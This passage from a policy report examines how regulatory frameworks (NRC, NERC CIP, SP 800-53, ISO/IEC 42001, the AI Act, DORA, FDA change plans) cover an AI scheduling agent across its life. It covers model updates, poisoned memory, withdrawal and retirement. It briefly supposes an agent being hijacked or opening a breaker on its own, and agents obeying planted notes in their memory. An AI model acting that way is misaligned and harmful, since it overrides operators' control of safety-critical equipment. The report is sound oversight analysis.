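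The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a separate cyber security rule for nuclear power stations, 10 CFR 73.54, in 2009. Each station must protect the computers that support safety, security and emergency response from cyber attacks, under a plan that the NRC approves and inspects. NERC's personnel standard exempts the systems covered by this rule.

The nuclear rule doesn't mention AI agents, but one part of it suits them better than NERC's list of five baseline items. The station must evaluate changes to protected equipment before making them. If an agent were part of that equipment and its supplier could replace the model without notice, the station couldn't evaluate the change beforehand. It would need a fixed model version, probably on its own computers.

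NRC guidance also favours one-way connections out of the most protected networks, like the data diode in section six. The cyber security rule mainly covers attacks, so a mistake by an agent that had not been attacked would fit better under the station's general safety rules. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations, so a station should check the current text before relying on these details.

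### Which incidents companies must report

According to ReliabilityFirst's *Technical Talk with RF* (2026), CIP-008-6 requires electricity companies to report some incidents to the industry's information-sharing centre and to CISA. A company must report within one hour of determining that a reportable incident has compromised or disrupted a covered system, and by the end of the next day for an unsuccessful attempt.

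NERC defines a cyber security incident as "a malicious act or suspicious event" that affects, or attempts to affect, protected systems in particular ways. If an attacker hijacked an agent and used it to open a breaker, that would clearly qualify. If the agent opened the breaker on its own, there would be no malicious act, but the event would look suspicious until someone found the cause. The safest course is to report the event and correct the report later. An agent that stayed in the business network and filed a bad outage request would probably not trigger the duty to report.

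The definition of an incident is broader for banks. They must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a sufficiently serious computer-security incident has occurred. The rule covers actual harm to a system or its information, whether or not anyone attacked it, so a payment agent that corrupted customer records by mistake could trigger a report.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is meant to create a common reporting duty across sectors. Companies would have to report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA's 2024 proposal would include water systems serving more than 3,300 people, so it could apply to the water utility as well as the electricity company.

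These duties begin only when a final rule takes effect. CISA postponed its target date for the rule to May 2026, so a company should confirm the rule's status before putting the deadlines in its incident plan. The law concerns harm to systems "without lawful authority", which describes an attacker, but lawyers could disagree about whether it also describes an agent that used its own valid account for something nobody had asked it to do.

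Bills before Congress to regulate the most advanced AI models had not become law by early December 2026. They are aimed mainly at developers, so they wouldn't set a new standard for the electricity company's agent account or rules for how the water utility supervises outage requests. Their main effect on operators would be indirect. If a regulator gained the power to block a dangerous model, a company whose agent depended on that model might have to replace it at short notice or plan its maintenance by hand.

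## How well do existing frameworks cover continuity?

In the example from section one, the water utility approved its agent in January, the supplier updated the model in March, and an engineer added a parts-ordering tool in May. Suppose that in July the agent misreads a work order about a hired pump and saves a note that one station has a spare fourth pump, although the hire company has already collected it. The engineer responsible for the agent leaves in September. In November the supplier withdraws the model at short notice, and the following January the utility retires the agent.

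After the approval, the utility itself decides on only two of these events, the new tool and the retirement. Change control usually starts when somebody in the organisation requests a change, so the other events may not trigger it.

### Which events call for a fresh review

The table shows whether each of five frameworks would make an organisation look at the agent again. No organisation falls under all five, so each column assumes a case its framework covers: an organisation that has adopted SP 800-53, a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a high-risk agent under the AI Act after December 2027, an agent on a medium-impact grid system under the NERC standards now in force, and a bank's agent that supports a critical function under DORA.

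| Event | SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act | NERC CIP | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: approval | Yes (CA-6) | Yes (8.2, 8.4) | Yes, by the supplier (Art. 43) | Yes, for software added to the system (CIP-010-4 R1) | If the change is major (Art. 8(3)) |
| March: new model | Yes, if the model is in the baseline (CM-3, CM-4); otherwise it depends on the supplier's contract (SA-9) | If significant (8.2, 8.4) | If substantial (Art. 3(23), 43(4)) | Not for a model hosted elsewhere (CIP-010-4 R1) | If major (Art. 8(3)) |
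| May: parts tool | Yes (CM-3, CM-4) | If significant (8.2, 8.4) | If substantial (Art. 3(23), 25(1), 43(4)) | Yes, if it adds software (CIP-010-4 R1) | Yes (Art. 9(4)(e)) |
| July: false note in memory | No; SI-7 looks for unauthorised changes | Only once somebody notices (8.1) | No, only general monitoring (Art. 26(5), 72) | No; the baseline leaves out memory | No, only general monitoring (Art. 10) |
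| September: engineer leaves | Not of the agent; close the engineer's accounts (PS-4) | Not of the agent; reassign the role (5.3, A.3.2) | No, but the user needs a competent overseer (Art. 26(2)) | Not of the agent; remove the engineer's access (CIP-004-7 R5) | No, but roles must stay clear (Art. 5(2)) |
| November: model withdrawn | Yes (CP-2, SA-22, CM-4) | If significant (8.2, 8.4) | Only of the replacement, if substantial (Art. 43(4)) | Only of recovery plans for covered systems (CIP-009-6 R3) | Yes, through the exit plan and continuity tests (Art. 28(8), 11(6)) |
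| Next January: retirement | Yes, of accounts, inventory and storage (AC-2, CM-8, MP-6) | No control specifically for it | No, but logs and documents must survive (Art. 18, 26(6)) | Only when covered hardware leaves service (CIP-011-3 R2) | If a supplier's contract ends (Art. 28(8)) |

One reading of the table is that the existing frameworks are good enough. An agent is software with an account and a supplier, and organisations already have inventories, change control and contingency plans for all three. If the utility lists the agent's model, tools and instructions in its inventory, most of the year's events will trigger a review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies lean towards this view, as section seven described.

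Others argue that the triggers miss what is special about agents. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which proposes a way to detect drift in agents, says that traditional change control would not catch a model provider's release, because the release is not a change event inside the customer's institution. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), revised memory, learned skills and new sub-agents can also undermine an approval.

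Each side is right about some events. If a competent organisation that followed the text in full would have reviewed the agent, the rule exists and the utility failed to apply it. The rule is missing if that organisation could have followed every clause and still missed the problem.

### Ongoing authorisation: the March update

US federal agencies have a well-developed method for keeping a system's approval current. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), a senior official examines the evidence about a system and personally accepts the risk of running it. Traditionally this authorisation has an expiry date. An agency can replace the expiry date with "ongoing authorisation" if the system has passed a complete initial review and the agency monitors the system's security controls well enough.

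The official then reviews the monitoring results at fixed intervals, and immediately after certain events. Each organisation defines these events itself, but NIST suggests several, including supply-chain changes that affect risk, a growing number of faults, and significant changes to the system. A change is significant if it is "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". NIST's examples include a new or upgraded application, and a new language model would also fit.

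The review can cover only the controls that the change affects, and the organisation can reuse earlier results for the rest. In March, the utility would have to retest whether the agent obeys planted notes and whether it simulates an outage before requesting it, but not whether the maintenance system rejects a second open request, because that limit doesn't depend on the model. The more limits the utility enforces outside the model, the less it has to retest after each update.

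The framework also warns that changes made by external providers "can be difficult to detect", and expects an agency that relies on a cloud service to ensure that the provider reports significant changes. So *Recursive Governance* is right about change control that starts only when the customer requests a change, but NIST's framework already contains the rule that the paper finds missing. If nobody reviews a March update at an organisation that uses the framework, the main problem is that the organisation failed to apply an existing rule. Electricity companies do lack such a rule, because NERC's baseline leaves out models hosted elsewhere.

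The rule is harder to apply for a small utility that can't negotiate its contract. The utility can still ask for a fixed model version, record the version name returned with each response, and run a few test cases with known results every morning. The daily tests are useful because the version name is only as reliable as the supplier's labelling.

*Recursive Governance* goes further and proposes suspending the agent immediately after a model change until it passes a new validation, with no exceptions for the two highest risk tiers. This keeps the assurance valid but interrupts the service. If a supplier released a new model every two months and each validation took two weeks, planners could be without the agent for 12 weeks a year.

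NIST also cautions that ongoing authorisation isn't practical for staff unless software does a substantial part of the monitoring. A utility that checks everything by hand would do better to keep an expiry date for each authorisation, perhaps six months after approval, and add a few triggers for earlier reviews.

### Change plans agreed in advance: the May tool

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices before manufacturers make them. The devices it regulates include AI software that analyses scans or suggests ventilator settings, and a significant change to such a device normally needs a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its original application.

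The plan has three parts. A description lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, including the results the new version must achieve. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make any change the plan describes, provided it follows the protocol and keeps a record.

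The FDA's guidance is voluntary, but under its 2024 edition, a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, confirm that the final version keeps that limit. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has already authorised such plans through all three of its main approval routes for devices.

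The utility could write a similar plan in January. The description might allow a newer model from the same developer. The protocol could require the new model to schedule 200 past overhauls and read 100 planted notes. The utility would reject the model if it filed a single unsafe request or obeyed more of the notes than its predecessor did. The impact assessment might include the risk that a faster model could file more requests than the supervisor can check.

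The parts tool would fall outside this plan and need a full review, because it lets the agent spend money, an ability nobody tested in January. SP 800-53 and DORA already call for that review, so if the engineer connects the tool without one, the utility has failed to apply an existing rule. Under ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, someone first has to decide that the change is significant or substantial. The utility could settle this in January by stating in writing that any tool with a new kind of permission counts as such a change.

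Two features of the FDA's system don't carry over to the utility. A device manufacturer decides when its own software changes, but the utility's supplier may replace the model before anyone has run the protocol, so the utility needs a contract that keeps the old model available during the tests. The FDA also provides an independent reviewer, which the utility lacks. Someone other than the planner who most wants the new model should therefore decide how good its results must be.

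### How far behaviour shifts between model versions

An update could be harmless, since newer models are usually more capable. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) examines how reliably newer models improve on a fixed task. The researchers kept the instructions the same and swapped in successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models. The models graded how well a passage answered a search query, and the researchers compared these grades with those of human assessors.

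Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with the assessors from 55.80% to 35.63% on one dataset. With a different set of instructions, the same move raised agreement from 38.95% to 45.06%. The update's effect therefore depended on the instructions, which people had written for earlier models. Chance is an unlikely explanation for such shifts, because agreement varied by less than 0.1 percentage points when the researchers repeated their Gemini tests three times.

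A newer model can also make new mistakes even if it is better on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the assessors more often than version 3.1, but it wrongly graded 5.7% of the passages that the older version had graded correctly. Grading passages is very different from scheduling pumps, so these percentages don't predict the utility's results. But results probably depend on the instructions in both tasks, because every agent runs on instructions that somebody adjusted until they worked with a particular model.

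*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers lost this way. On one set of short programming problems, the old models solved between 121 and 296, depending on the pair of versions, and their successors failed on 17 to 40 of those. All the models were small, so larger ones may have fewer negative flips.

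Suppose January's model handles 180 of the utility's 200 saved cases correctly and March's model handles 184. The new model might have corrected 14 of the old model's errors but failed 10 cases that the old model handled correctly, a negative flip rate of 10 in 180, or 5.6%. If one of those 10 concerns the station that supplies the hospital, the utility is worse off despite the higher score. It can discover this only by comparing the results case by case, so it has to keep January's individual results as well as the overall score.

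Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that an update was likely to break a given answer. No sign worked best for every task and pair of versions, and many of those they tried require access to a model's internal calculations, which commercial suppliers don't normally provide. So the utility can't safely retest only the cases that look risky.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests a simpler measure of change. The organisation gives both versions the same requests and calculates how often they choose different types of outcome, such as acting, declining or asking a person. If all 24 of the utility's changed cases switched between filing a request and declining to file one, the figure would be 24 in 200, or 12%. A high figure isn't necessarily bad, but the comparison shows staff which cases to read. The measure misses cases where both versions file a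 request but the new one picks a dangerous week, so *RADE* recommends also scoring whether the answers are correct.

Test results can change even without an announced update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual study in which database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have silently changed its infrastructure. But language models can also answer the same request differently by chance, and one failure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Running each test 20 times on both days would have given much stronger evidence.

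The same study found that some newer Claude versions changed the format of structured output. This hardly matters for a chatbot, but the program around an agent has to read the model's tool calls. If the new model puts the pump number in a different field, the program may reject the request or, worse, accept it for the wrong pump.

The January evaluation is therefore good evidence about the agent as it was in January. Each later change to the model, tools or memory makes it weaker evidence about the current agent, and the utility has no fixed rate for estimating how quickly it weakens.

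### The July note and the September departure

The false note is the clearest case of a missing rule. SP 800-53's integrity control is meant to detect unauthorised changes to information, but the agent is authorised to write to its own memory. The other frameworks call for monitoring in general terms, which helps only if somebody knows what to look for. Nannini and colleagues reported in April that the European Commission's AI Office had published no guidance on changes in an agent's behaviour while it is running. A rule would fit well in NIST's overlays for agents, which are still at the proposal stage.

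The note causes harm by changing a habit. If the agent believes that the station has a spare pump, it may run fewer simulations before requesting an outage there. The model, tools, instructions and account are still as they were when the utility approved them. The five governments' agencies recommend checking the agent's goal, but that wouldn't catch the note either, because the goal hasn't changed.

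*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discusses a strict remedy. Software would compute a digital fingerprint of the agent's instructions, model, tools and memory, and tie the agent's credential to it. Any change would invalidate the credential until somebody approved the agent again. This would work well for tools, which change a few times a year. But memory can change on every run, so the utility's agent would stop almost daily, and staff would soon approve the changes without reading them. The fingerprint also shows only that the memory has changed, not whether the new entry is true.

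*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a more practical test, which is whether a change, regardless of its size, affects something the approval relied on. For example, a note that an overhaul of pump 3 took four days needs no review, but a note about how many pumps a station has does, because the utility's tests in January relied on that number coming from the official equipment register.

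Somebody still has to sort the entries, and using a language model to do it would recreate the original problem. The utility could instead use ordinary software to restrict the memory to durations and crew preferences, entered in fixed fields, so that the agent has nowhere to record a fourth pump. Like the fixed form in section two, this would lose some useful observations, so the utility might send free-text notes to a planner for weekly review.

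The engineer's departure falls between the two kinds of failure. Every framework in the table deals with the person who leaves, usually by closing accounts or reassigning duties. SP 800-53 also requires the organisation to keep access to systems that the leaver controlled, and to assign managers to its accounts. If the engineer had managed the agent's account, the organisation would have to name a successor. None of the frameworks requires the successor to review the agent.

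NIST does have such a rule for the senior official who accepted the risk. A new official must read the authorisation file and either sign a new decision or take further action. The utility could extend this rule to the agent's owner, and suspend the agent if nobody has signed within two weeks. Reading the file would help a new owner understand the agent's instructions. For example, the engineer may have written "avoid Tuesdays" because of the factory that fills its tanks that day, and a successor who doesn't know the reason might delete the line while tidying up.

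### Could the planners do the work themselves?

ISO 22301, the standard for business continuity, requires an organisation to work out how long it could do without each important activity before the harm became unacceptable, and to set a shorter target for restoring it. The organisation must then prepare plans, practise them, and review its analysis after significant changes. SP 800-53 has comparable controls for contingency plans (CP-2), training (CP-3) and tests (CP-4).

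The utility might decide that it can postpone overhauls for three weeks without much risk, and aim to have planners scheduling by hand within one week. If the agent controlled the pumps directly, the same analysis would give limits of hours instead of weeks. The standard applies to the activity whatever software supports it, so it already covers scheduling done by an agent. It fails if nobody revises the analysis when the agent is introduced, and the plan still assumes that three planners do this work every day.

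It is less certain that the planners would still be good at scheduling by hand. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may account for part of the drop. But these doctors were still performing colonoscopies regularly, while the utility's planners might schedule nothing by hand for a year and could lose more of their skill.

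Contingency tests can miss this kind of loss. Planners can pass a drill that checks whether they can open the old spreadsheet even if they have forgotten which questions to ask. A better drill would give them a past case with a hidden conflict, such as a request to overhaul pump A while pump B is dismantled, and test whether they notice it. The utility could also have them do the scheduling without the agent for one week every quarter. The agent would be unused for about 8% of its working year, which is a reasonable sacrifice for a working fallback.

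The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "graceful degradation", which means that a system keeps some of its functions when others fail. If the utility's agent failed, a conventional script could still list the overdue overhauls and simulate each one for the next eight weeks. The script couldn't interpret a technician's note, but it would leave the planners with much less to do than if they had only a spreadsheet.

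A fallback also makes the assurance rules easier to enforce. Under NIST's framework, if the responsible official denies authorisation to a running system, all its activity stops. An official who knows that the planners can cope without the system for a month is far more likely to deny authorisation than one who fears an immediate backlog.

### The November withdrawal

Companies have already lost access to models at short notice. In June 2025 the chief executive of Windsurf, which sells an AI coding tool, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. At the time, the press was reporting that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf looked for capacity from other providers and stopped offering those models to free users unless they brought their own access key.

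OpenAI had given even less notice in March 2023, when it announced that it would shut down its Codex programming models in three days. Researchers protested that they would be unable to reproduce published results, and OpenAI kept the models available to them.

Windsurf's customers were in a similar position to the water utility. They had a contract with the toolmaker, which depended on another company's model. The utility might learn that the model has been withdrawn only when its agent stops, and any notice period given to its supplier may have expired by then.

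DORA covers continuity best, through its rules on subcontractors and exit plans. SP 800-53 requires organisations to replace unsupported components or find another source of support, and ISO 22301 includes suppliers in continuity planning. For organisations that use those documents, a November crisis would again mean they had not applied an existing rule. The AI Act has no general duty to keep a service running. NERC's recovery standard covers certain grid systems, and would apply to a model in someone else's data centre only if the model were part of such a system.

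None of these documents deals well with many organisations depending on the same model. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared AI suppliers can expose otherwise independent operators to a common failure, and find that existing frameworks give infrastructure operators limited guidance on vendor-controlled models. A utility might ordinarily borrow planners from a neighbour in an emergency, but if both utilities' agents relied on the same model and it failed, the neighbour would need its planners for its own work.

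A spare model from another developer, as suggested for the bank in section eight, would help, but the two kinds of continuity conflict here. The results of January's tests don't apply to the spare model. If a proper evaluation takes three weeks and the notice is five days, the utility must either run an agent it hasn't tested or do without one for more than two weeks. It can avoid this choice by including the spare model in its change plan and testing it every quarter. It should also expect to rewrite some of the instructions, because even two versions of the same model can respond to them very differently.

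### Handing over half-finished work

When the model becomes unavailable, the agent will be in the middle of several jobs. Suppose it has read four work orders without acting on them, filed three outage requests that are awaiting approval, and arranged two approved overhauls for which the purchasing agent has ordered parts.

The four work orders can go back to the planners. The supervisor should hold the three requests until somebody repeats the simulations. The two approved overhauls need attention first, because crews and suppliers are already acting on them. A planner has to find out what the agent had arranged and what it still meant to do. If the planner wrongly assumes that the agent booked a crane, the crew will arrive and be unable to lift the motor. If the planner doesn't know about the parts, the utility may pay for them twice.

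The contingency controls in SP 800-53 include transaction recovery, which restores a database to a consistent state after a failure. That doesn't solve this problem, because the maintenance system, the purchasing system and the calendar may each be consistent while the overhaul is only half arranged. The frameworks in the table contain no specific rule for handing an agent's unfinished work to people, though a good contingency plan could include one.

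The remedy takes little effort if the utility prepares it in advance. After every step, the program around the model could add a line to a job file outside the agent, recording what the agent has done, whom it has told, what comes next and by when. The utility can't leave this until the end, because the model won't be available to write a summary after it is withdrawn.

Returning work to the agent after an outage needs the same care. ISO 22301 requires a documented process for returning from temporary measures to normal work. If planners rescheduled a pump overhaul by phone during the outage and never recorded the change, the restored agent would schedule the overhaul again.

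### Retirement in January

Older rules cover retirement best. When a US agency takes a system out of operation, NIST's framework requires it to wipe storage media, keep the necessary records, update its inventory, notify users and check whether other systems relied on the retired one for their security. Under SP 800-53, the agency must also remove accounts. If a retired agent's account still works a year later, an organisation that uses these documents has failed to apply an existing rule.

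The agent may have a refresh token on the authorisation server and a place on the purchasing agent's list of trusted callers, as well as its accounts. The supplier may hold copies of its logs. ISO/IEC 42001 is less helpful because none of its 38 listed controls is specifically about retirement, although one covers recording the skills needed to decommission an AI system.

Deciding whether to delete the agent's memory is harder, because it contains details of the network that an attacker could use but may also be the only evidence of why the agent requested a particular outage. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping a high-risk system's logs doesn't settle what to do with memory. A sensible compromise is to store one copy offline, with a named owner and a deletion date.

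The utility will probably replace the agent with a newer one, and the quickest way to make the new agent useful is to give it the old one's memory. That memory would include the note about the fourth pump. The frameworks would require a review of the new agent, but they don't specifically require anyone to check the memory it receives. The utility should start the new agent with an empty memory and copy over only the entries that a planner has compared with the equipment register.
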